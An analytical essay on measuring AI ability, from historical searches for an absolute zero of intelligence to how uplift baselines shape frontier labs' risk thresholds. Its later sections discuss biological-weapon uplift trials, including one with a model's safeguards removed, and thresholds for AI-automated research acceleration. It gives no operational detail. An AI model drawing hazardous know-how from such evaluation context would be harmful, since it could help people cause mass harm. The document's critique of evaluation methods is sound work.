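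On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on skills relevant to AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the lengths of the new tasks are at least partly estimates.

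The same models did much worse when success required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence that a model can do other kinds of week-long work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, when the length of task its systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Kwa and colleagues had looked for such a divergence in 2025 by rating their tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or limited resources. Systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar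 rate on messier and less messy ones. Naam's evidence is more recent and comes from real work, though it covers only a few months at one company. The 2025 study scored even its messier tasks automatically, so it couldn't test whether progress is slower where no program can judge the result.

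## Looking for an absolute zero of ability

Physicists located absolute zero long before anyone could cool a substance close to it. At constant pressure, a gas loses about 1/273 of its 0 °C volume for each degree of cooling. Extending this trend to zero volume gives about −273 °C, and the result is nearly the same for hydrogen, nitrogen and air. In the 1920s, psychologists tried to find a zero of intelligence similarly, by extending patterns in test results to people far less able than any they had tested. With such a zero, they could have said that one person is twice as able as another. Human time doesn't allow such comparisons, because zero minutes doesn't mean zero ability.

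### Where the differences between people vanish

Two age groups can go on the same scale if they have answered some of the same questions. Thurstone (1925), in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, assumed that ability is roughly normally distributed within each age group. The percentage of a group that answers a question correctly then determines the question's position relative to the group's mean. A question that 50% answer correctly lies at the mean, and one that 16% answer correctly lies one standard deviation above it.

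Suppose 16% of a younger group and 98% of an older group answer one question correctly, while 2% and 91% answer a second one correctly. If ability is normally distributed in each group, the two questions lie about 1 and 2 standard deviations above the younger group's mean, and about 2 and 1.33 below the older group's. The distance between the questions is therefore one standard deviation of the younger group but two thirds of a standard deviation of the older group, so ability in the older group is 1.5 times as spread out. If the younger group's standard deviation is the unit, the older group's mean is 4 units higher. A third question can test the assumption of normal distributions. If 7% of the younger group answer it correctly, about 95% of the older group should.

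If we call the younger group's mean 4, the older group's is 8, but this doesn't make the older group twice as able, because we chose the 4 arbitrarily. Thurstone (1928), in *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*, proposed placing zero where the spread within a group would vanish. Here the spread rises from 1.0 to 1.5 as the mean rises from 4 to 8, or by 0.125 per unit. If the spread keeps falling at this rate below 4, it reaches zero at −4. Measured from there, the means are 8 and 12, so the older group is 1.5 times as able. Thurstone also used his zero to estimate the age at which the intelligence measured by tests begins.

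The method has some logic behind it. If nobody can have less than zero ability, everyone in a group that averages zero must be at zero, so the group has no spread. But a group with no spread can also have an average well above zero. For example, all adults can count to three, and they barely differ in their ability to do it.

The calculated zero is also very sensitive to the spreads. In the table, only the older group's spread changes. The younger group's spread stays at 1.0, and the means stay at 4 and 8.

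| Spread of the older group | Position of the zero | Older group's ability as a multiple of the younger group's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | −4 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | −6 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | −16 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | none | none |

With a sample of 100 children, a spread of 1.5 would have a standard error of about 0.1, so sampling error alone could easily move the zero from −4 to −6 or −2.7. Testing more age groups would reduce this error.

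The last column of the table equals the first because, on a line through the zero, the ratio between two groups' means always equals the ratio between their spreads. So saying that the older children are 1.5 times as able as the younger ones means saying that they differ from one another 1.5 times as much as the younger ones do. More precise data won't persuade someone who doubts that these two ratios measure the same thing.

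Thurstone had good reason to look at the spreads. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, he objected that other researchers used a group's spread as a fixed unit even though it changes from one age to another. That objection doesn't depend on where the zero lies, but finding the zero requires the straight line to continue through ages at which children can't take the tests. Bayley (1949), who followed a small group of children from birth to 18, wrote that a study of mental growth would ideally use a single test for the whole period, calibrated in absolute units. Without such a test, researchers have to assume that the spread shrinks towards zero in infancy, because they can't check it.

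### Growth curves that reach back before birth

Another way to look for a zero is to trace each child's growth backwards. Researchers did this with test results from Chicago schools, using Rasch models to put the reading and mathematics questions of eight school grades on common scales. In a random sample of 248 children, growth slowed with age, and ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of age plus a constant:

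ability = a + b × ln(age + C)

The best whole-number value of C was 1 year for reading and 2 years for mathematics. The researchers took the lowest useful value of the logarithm to be zero, which occurs where age + C equals 1. This put the zero of reading ability at birth and that of mathematical ability a year before birth, or roughly at conception. These zeros lay at −15.3 log-odds units on the reading scale and −22.6 on the mathematics scale. They pointed out that infants show signs of counting before they can talk, whereas reading builds on words a child must first hear.

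The result depends on measuring age in years. In months, the reading curve uses ln(age + 12), which differs from the original logarithm only by a constant and so fits the data equally well. But this logarithm is zero 11 months before birth, where age + 12 equals 1. For mathematics, the zero moves to 23 months before birth, more than a year before conception. The location of a true zero of ability could not depend on whether we count children's ages in months or years.

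Logarithms also have no lowest value, so the ability given by the formula falls without limit as age + C approaches zero, and the curve has no absolute zero of ability. The researchers considered only whole years for C, so their rule could only put the zero at birth or a whole number of years before or after it. Better data might still show that mathematics starts earlier than reading, but neither date is evidence of an absolute zero.

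### Forty psychologists and the easiest possible task

In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927), Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues looked for the zero in tasks instead of people. They wanted to find the point at which a task requires "just barely not any" intellect, and expected it to be as useful to psychology as the absolute zero of temperature is to physics.

Thorndike and colleagues' scale had 17 sets of tasks, labelled A to Q, in sentence completion, arithmetic, vocabulary and following directions. Each set had 40 tasks, and a person passed by getting at least 20 right. Adults with a mental age of about three could pass set A, while only the most able fifth of college graduates could pass set Q. They used the results of overlapping groups of test-takers to estimate that Q was 20 units harder than A, where one unit was the standard deviation of ability among ninth-grade pupils.

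To extend the scale below A, they proposed experiments with animals. They would give some tasks to both people and chimpanzees, others to chimpanzees and monkeys, and so on through dogs, rats, turtles and fish down to earthworms. The shared tasks would connect all the groups, and the zero would be a task slightly easier than the easiest one an earthworm can master. They lacked the time and facilities, so they asked 40 psychologists to rank 56 easy tasks by how much intellect each would require of a 20-year-old.

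Spitting out something bitter and keeping something sweet in the mouth ranked lowest. Thorndike and colleagues thought that people probably do these things without any learning. Two tasks ranked slightly higher were not trying to pull off one's own fingers or toes, and responding differently to one's best friend than to strangers, which even very dull animals can learn to do in their own way. Thorndike's group placed zero between the two pairs.

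Thorndike and colleagues measured the distance between tasks by how much the 40 psychologists disagreed in ranking them. If 20 rank one task above another and 20 do the reverse, the tasks are equally difficult, and the smaller the minority, the further apart they are. The size of a gap is hard to judge when rankings are nearly unanimous, so the researchers moved up from the bottom in short steps between groups of tasks. Set A was 4.7 times as far from the lower pair as from set C, and 4 times as far from the upper pair. They took the middle value and placed zero 4.35 times as far from A as C is. Since test results put C about 5.3 units above A, A was 23 units above zero, and Q was 43.

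On these figures, the most difficult set was less than twice as difficult as the easiest, and a three-year-old had already reached about two thirds of his or her eventual height of intellect. Thorndike and colleagues expected many critics to call such ratios "preposterous". They estimated that the small number of judges alone gave the 23 units a probable error of about 2, and conceded that the true figure might be as low as 10. Set Q would then be at 30, three times as difficult as set A.

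The 20-unit gap between the sets is the same in either case because it comes from test results, whereas the distance to zero comes from opinions. To combine the two, Thorndike and colleagues had to assume that a given amount of disagreement represents the same difference in difficulty at every level. They could compare disagreement with test results only between A and C, but they used that comparison over more than four times the distance. The animal experiments would have been better evidence, although someone would still have had to decide which of an earthworm's responses count as intellect.

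They replied to the critics that people confuse the height of an intellect with its total size. Hard tasks far outnumber easy ones, so a person who can reach height 40 may be able to do 20, 200 or even 2,000 times as many tasks as a person who can reach only 20. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that an agreed zero would still leave the ratio between two people's intellects unsettled. The ratio could be 2 if we compare the hardest task each can do, or perhaps 2,000 if we compare the number of tasks.

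The ranking also assumes a human test-taker. The psychologists considered opening a door by its knob easier than naming something with four legs. A chatbot can name something with four legs but can't open a door without a robot body, so the tasks near zero would have to be ordered differently for AI.

### Tasks that demand none of an ability

Recent work on AI has looked for a zero that needs no extrapolation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating how much of each ability a task demands. Level 0 means the task doesn't require the ability, levels 1 to 4 describe rising demands, and 5+ covers everything above them. Each level has three example tasks.

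Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, one of which is volume. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require a better grasp of arithmetic. A separate rating from 0 to 100 records how hard it is to guess the answer.

A question about a girl who looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which of several groups overlap might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

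Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each ability, they plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand and estimated the model's ability from the curve. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions at level 1 for logical reasoning, 70% at level 2, 40% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. Test theory usually defines ability as the level at which success falls to 50%, which gives this model an ability of about 2.7. Unlike a position on the Epoch index, this estimate doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

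The 18 estimates form a profile of the model. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though it has more than enough of the others. Their program trained on the demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than programs trained on the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. In the profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning were stronger in models that work through a problem at length before answering.

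A demand of zero is a more convincing zero than the earlier ones, because a simple sum clearly requires no understanding of other minds. But demand is a property of the task, so a system that fails every task at level 1 may still have a little of the ability.

### Whether level 4 is twice level 2

Romero and colleagues, several of whom helped create the rubrics, describe the demand levels as a ratio scale with an absolute zero. But a ratio scale also needs equal steps. Raters only match each task to the description that fits it best, which doesn't ensure that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. If we renamed levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, raters would still put the same tasks in the same groups. Level 0 would still mean no demand, but the top group would have four times the value of the middle group instead of twice. Reese, in his account of Norman Campbell's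 theory, states the general principle that numerals can express only the relations that experiments have shown to hold between the things measured.

The successful predictions don't settle whether ability has an absolute zero. In the example with four abilities, we can predict failure just by knowing that the task demands more of the second ability than the system has. Renaming the levels in the same way for tasks and systems leaves that comparison unchanged. A prediction program that uses cut-offs, such as "logical demand above level 2", would be just as accurate with the new names.

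Romero and colleagues add that the rubrics are meant to form a scale on which doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. That would make the steps comparable, but the rule can't be right as stated. If a system started with log-odds of 2, they would fall to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with each doubling of demand, but never reach zero. Zero log-odds is a 50% chance, so the system would succeed more than half the time at even the most demanding task. A rule that halved the odds instead would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to show that the rubric levels follow it.

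### Levels based on the world's population

To give the levels a common unit, Romero and colleagues propose to define them by how many people can do a task:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, one that 10% can do is at level 1, one that 1% can do is at level 2, and so on.

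Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these tasks. Romero and colleagues therefore collected results from five sources, including the PISA and TIMSS school studies, and asked language models to estimate how the whole world would do. The models received the question, the success rate of the people tested, and descriptions of that group and of the world's population. To check the method, they gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate how the full sample did.

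On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for using the subgroup's result unchanged. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates also correlated less well with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup results did (about 0.83), so the language models seem to have made the ranking of the questions worse. This is a bad sign for estimating results for the whole world, which requires a much larger extrapolation.

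Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated shares with the rubric levels. The best base differed between rubrics, so the rubrics do not all have the same equal steps. It was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for reasoning about one's own thinking and 5.1 for knowledge. Going up two levels would therefore make success about 1,000 times as rare for volume but only 26 times as rare for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the best base was close to 1, which means tasks at higher levels were hardly more difficult for people. For understanding other minds, the higher levels were slightly easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a shortage of examples.

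Romero and colleagues treat these differences as a reason to recalibrate the rubrics. Using a separate base for each ability would work if that ability's levels were evenly spaced. But the formula fails with a base of 1, because no power of 1 equals 10%. In that case the rubric itself has to change. Romero and colleagues recognise this and suggest moving levels down and writing harder tasks for the top.

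### What changes when the population changes

The ratios on this scale depend on whom we count. Suppose one person in ten is a graduate, and three tasks have these success rates:

| Task | Share of the world | Level | Share of graduates | Level among graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1% | 2 | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3 | 1% | 2 |

Task 2 is twice as difficult as task 1 by the first standard and 3.3 times as difficult by the second. In the world as a whole, the step from task 1 to task 2 equals the step from task 2 to task 3, but among graduates it is only 0.7 times as large. Changing the population therefore changes the relative sizes of the steps, which changing the unit or moving the zero would not do. A system that can just manage task 2 would be either twice or 3.3 times as able as one that can just manage task 1, depending on the standard, although neither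 system belongs to either population.

Everyone can do a task at level zero, but it may still require ability. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face, but for decades computers could not. A system that fails at a task everyone can do should be below zero, but the formula can't produce a negative level because the share of people who succeed can't exceed 100%. At the other end, a task that only one person in 8 billion can do is at level 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has no level. The scale is therefore least useful for the weakest systems and for any that surpass all humans.

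Romero and colleagues replaced an earlier rule of thumb, log_B(√B/p), which placed every task half a level higher than their formula does. Under the old rule, a task that everyone could do was at level 0.5, and tasks with success rates of 10% and 1% were at levels 1.5 and 2.5, so the ratio of those two levels was 1.67 instead of 2. The new formula is more natural, but both formulas put the tasks in the same order and the same distances apart.

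### A system with no computing power

A ratio scale of ability needs a zero point and a definite distance from that zero to every other system. AI may seem to offer a more literal zero than people do, because a program given no computing power does nothing and so has no ability. This shows that "no ability" is a meaningful condition for a machine, but it doesn't establish how far other systems are from it.

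The relation between training computation and capability doesn't supply distances from an absolute zero. In the Llama models that Ho and colleagues studied, ten times as much training computation added about 9 points on the Epoch index. If the pattern continued downwards, each tenfold cut would remove another 9 points without ever bringing computation to zero, so a system with no training computation would be infinitely far below every other system. Strengths like those in the Bradley–Terry model would put that system at zero, but their ratios are ratios of odds, not of ability.

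Measuring ability by computing power would give a true zero and clear ratios, but computing power is a resource, not an ability. A pocket calculator uses very little of it and is still better at long division than many large language models working without tools.

### Whether physics also rests on agreement

Romero and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that units in physics also rest on agreement. The metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and the freezing and boiling points of water provided the fixed points for temperature. They see no reason in principle why cognitive abilities can't have units of the same kind. They reject the charge that it is circular to measure people on a scale derived from people, arguing that one could take the average length of a human foot as a unit and then use it to measure feet and everything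 else.

They are right that a scale can begin with an arbitrary reference and that the foot isn't circular. But choosing different people as the reference changes the ratios on the population scale, while it leaves the ratios between lengths in feet unchanged. If we replaced the average foot of the world's population with the average foot of graduates, every length in feet might change by a few per cent, but a table twice as long as another would still be twice as long. Joining rods end to end fixes the ratios between lengths, so people only have to agree on the unit.

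The early history of the thermometer is a closer comparison. Instrument makers could agree to call freezing 0 and boiling 100, but mercury and alcohol thermometers still gave different readings in between because the two liquids expand differently as they warm. Choosing mercury settled which numbers to use, but didn't show that mercury expands equally for equal steps in temperature. Similarly, the shares of different populations can each provide a scale of difficulty, but the spacing differs between scales.

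Physicists later found a way to define temperature ratios that doesn't depend on the liquid or the fixed points. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, related temperature to the heat flowing through an ideal engine. If the engine takes in 400 joules from a hot source and gives off 300 to a cold one, the hot source has 4/3 the absolute temperature of the cold one, whatever the engine is made of. The zero on this scale matches the one physicists had found by extending the lines for gases.

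To support an absolute zero of ability, independent methods would similarly need to give about the same ratio for the same two people or systems. Researchers could begin by applying Thurstone's method and Thorndike's to the same age groups. Until such methods agree, the population scale is more useful for statements that don't need a zero, such as "this system reliably solves tasks that only one person in a hundred can solve." That statement has an explicit reference group, and researchers could confirm or correct it with better sampling of people.

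## Choosing the comparison for risk and uplift claims

Safety decisions about a new model often rest on how much more people can do with it than without it, which evaluators call uplift. "Without it" can mean working with no tools, searching the web or using an older chatbot, and the evaluator's choice becomes the zero point of the measurement. Suppose novices complete a task 2% of the time with no tools, 10% with a web search, 25% with an older chatbot and 30% with a new one. The new chatbot makes success 15 times as likely as with no tools, 3 times as likely as with a web search and 1.2 times as likely as with the older chatbot.

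### Four comparison conditions

| Comparison | Question it answers | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | How much do the model and any other resources add to what people already know? | Easy to repeat, but few people work this way |
| Internet without AI | How much does AI add to ordinary research? | Evaluators have to block more and more of the ordinary internet |
| An older AI model | How much does this release add to what people could already use? | The reference rises with each release |
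| Tools of a fixed year | How much have new tools added since then? | The meaning stays the same, but nobody can fully recreate the condition |

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that the company compares its models with the internet because the internet is the "most easily accessible alternative". That was a good reason when chatbots were new, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and for many people the easiest alternative to a new chatbot is an older one. An internet-only control group therefore increasingly represents how people found information in earlier years.

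If evaluators don't keep the control group from using AI, the measured uplift shrinks. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%. If half the control group uses AI, that group averages 30%, and the ratio between the two groups' success rates falls from 2 to 1.33, even though the AI is as useful as before.

Comparing a new model with an older one avoids this problem and shows what the new release adds. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial that compared the model with both an older model and a control group. Participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only the comparison with Opus 4.6 would not learn how much help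 both models give beyond what the control group had.

A fixed year is the hardest baseline to test. Even if evaluators block chatbots on a participant's computer, they can't remove what the participant has learned from chatbots since that year or restore the web pages of the time. They usually have to approximate the baseline with an internet-only group or ask experts to estimate it.

### A trial with 153 novices

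Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model a complex virology procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of the time. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group. Four people in that group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

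The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI seems not to have helped if we use the first estimate, and to have helped by about 40% if we use the second.

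The main outcome depends on only nine people who finished. If one more person had finished in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, a ratio of 1.23. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated afterwards that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

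The later analysis used all five tasks, which gave it many more successes to work with. The AI group did better on four of them, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. The statistical model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so results from one task affect the estimates for the others. For the core tasks, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, while the direct count gives 0.79. Most of this difference therefore comes from using results from one task to estimate the others, and less from measuring success on a single typical task instead of three in a row.

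Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial. They turned to the pooled analysis because so few people had finished, which is a reason to trust its estimate of 1.42 less. But the pooled analysis uses more of the data, and it agrees with a separate finding that more of the AI group had got past 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Both intervals include 1, so neither analysis establishes that AI helped, and both are compatible with a modest benefit. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

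A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect with the same kind of control group. It reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with adjusted accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because the study labels its interval (2.63 to 6.87) that way, and those accuracies give an odds ratio of about 3.9 but a simple ratio of about 3.4. Even 3.4 is far above the first study's 1.42. The tasks were questions and programming exercises done at a computer, which may explain much of the gap, since reading a correct answer takes less skill than carrying it out by hand.

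### Why an uplift ratio needs a true zero

The main outcome in Hong's trial is the number of people who finished. Zero means that nobody finished, so a ratio between two groups makes sense. Many uplift studies instead grade each participant's work with a rubric, a list of points for different parts of the task. A ratio of rubric scores makes sense only if a score of 0 means no progress.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's tests at release, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a rubric. The control group, which had basic internet resources, averaged 25%. The group that also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times.

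Suppose 15 of the rubric's 100 points reward steps that anyone would complete. Removing those points would leave the groups with 10 and 48 points and raise the uplift to 4.8 times, even though the participants' plans hadn't changed. The difference between the groups would still be 38 points. Easy points move a rubric's zero in the same way that easy questions move a benchmark's.

The size of the ratio mattered because Anthropic had defined its risk limits in terms of it. According to its threat analysis, an uplift of at most 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The 15 easy points are hypothetical, but they would move the same result from below the lower limit almost to the upper one.

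The upper limit of 5 times was also out of reach in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would be an uplift of only 4 times. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* makes this point and quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, it was unreachable too, since the difference couldn't exceed 75 points. A less able control group makes a model look more dangerous. If this one had averaged 10%, a score of 50% would have been enough to reach 5 times.

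Small groups also make the ratio unstable. Anthropic reported both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If these are margins of error, the uplift would have been 5.25 times with a control average at the bottom of its range (12%) and 1.7 times with one at the top (38%). The measured uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3.

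The difference of 38 points is safer than the ratio, but it still counts every point equally. All the participants' plans contained critical failures. If only workable plans count, both groups scored zero and the ratio is undefined. Evaluators should therefore publish both groups' scores and the number of usable results. They can also grade the work of someone who made no serious attempt, to see how many points the rubric awards for it.

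### References written into rules

Rules about AI also compare models with a reference, which can be fixed or moving. The EU's AI Act uses a moving reference to place extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes every model with "high-impact capabilities". As quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, these are capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Taken literally, this definition means that a model can leave the class without changing, because a better one has appeared. It also means that the class can never be empty, since some models are always the most advanced, even if they are harmless.

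The Act pairs this definition with a fixed threshold. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model above the threshold stays above it even if competitors overtake the model. But the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", so this reference can move too.

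The definition also leaves open how close to the leaders a model must be to "match" them. A study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes combining many benchmarks into a few capability scores with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores on which models differ most. Such a score can rank models, but someone still has to choose the cut-off and decide whether to move it when a new model takes the lead.

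OpenAI defines its risk thresholds against baselines from fixed years. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, including that the risk must be "net new". A risk that people could create just as easily without AI would presumably fail this test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the thresholds. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI self-improvement, High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' own 2024 baseline.

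The choice of baseline year has a large effect on measured uplift. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a 2021 baseline. Chatbots such as ChatGPT came later, so all the help they give counts as uplift, even if every competing chatbot gives the same help. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold uses a 2024 baseline, which includes the AI coding assistants researchers already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a team succeeds 4% of the time with the tools of 2021, 8% with the best AI of 2023 and 24% with a new model. The new model's uplift is sixfold against OpenAI's 2021 baseline and threefold against Anthropic's 2023 baseline.

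OpenAI's dates may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, which classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

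### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how fast AI improves. One way to meet it is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research. The policy measures this against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models "in the absence of significant AI contributions".

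Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Twice that pace is a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. As with the Epoch index, "double" makes sense only if the steps of the capability scale are equal. The policy also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress.

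The reference has changed since the policy's third version took effect in February 2026. The earlier wording referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic, 2026). The current wording gives no years, so whoever applies it has to decide when AI's own contribution became significant. On the Epoch index, doubling the pace from before April 2024 would require 16.6 points a year, while doubling the faster pace since then would require 31.

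METR investigated Anthropic's pace in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to determine whether the pace has doubled.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that METR's reference period began in March 2024. If AI was already speeding up research during that period, the reference pace is too fast and the true ratio is higher. The true ratio could also be lower, because Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, a METR caveat that Chan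 and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. For example, if the old pace was 12 points a year instead of a measured 10, a new pace of 19 would be 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.9.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

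Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model also rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had to imagine the no-AI baseline, which nobody observed and which will become harder to imagine the longer they work with AI. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason for the policy not to use productivity as its measure.

METR and Anthropic have disagreed about when the threshold was met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty,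 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes. An expected doubling gives earlier warning but is harder for anyone else to verify. Earlier warning matters because Anthropic has admitted that it did not always notice acceleration promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

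### Fixed or moving

A fixed reference keeps slow changes visible. Suppose a rule requires new safeguards when a model raises people's success rate to at least 1.5 times what it was with the previous model. If each new model raises the rate to 1.3 times the previous one, the rule never applies, even though the success rate after five releases is 3.7 times what it was at the start. If the rule always compared models with the starting point, it would apply at the second release, when the ratio reaches 1.69. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on some biology questions, it had no human baseline and could only compare the model with earlier ones. It warned of a "frog-boiling effect" and declined to treat scores similar to those of earlier models as strong evidence of safety.

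Harm depends on what people can do, and a competitor's release doesn't reduce what they can do. If the reference moves to include each new release, every company can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, even if the releases together add a great deal.

The case for a moving reference is that a decision about one model can affect only what that model adds. In the example at the start of this section, if the older chatbot remains available, withholding the new one lowers a novice's chance of success from 30% to 25%, not to 10%. Strict safeguards on the new model alone would heavily burden its users and prevent little harm. Anthropic makes a related argument in its policy, saying that the risk to society depends on all developers together and declining to commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

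A fixed reference can also stop being useful once models pass it. Experts averaged 22.1% on a virology test with images, and Anthropic used their score as a threshold. By 2025 even Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, had passed it, and Anthropic stopped treating the test as informative. In 2026 Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Both are above the expert threshold, so it doesn't distinguish them, but comparing them directly shows a difference of 9.1 percentage points.

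The fixed reference, a group with the internet but no AI, seems the better choice for deciding whether a dangerous capability calls for safeguards, because the answer shouldn't depend on what competitors have released. The moving reference, a group with the best AI already available, is better for deciding whether restricting one particular model would help. An evaluator who needs both answers can run both groups alongside a third that has the new model.

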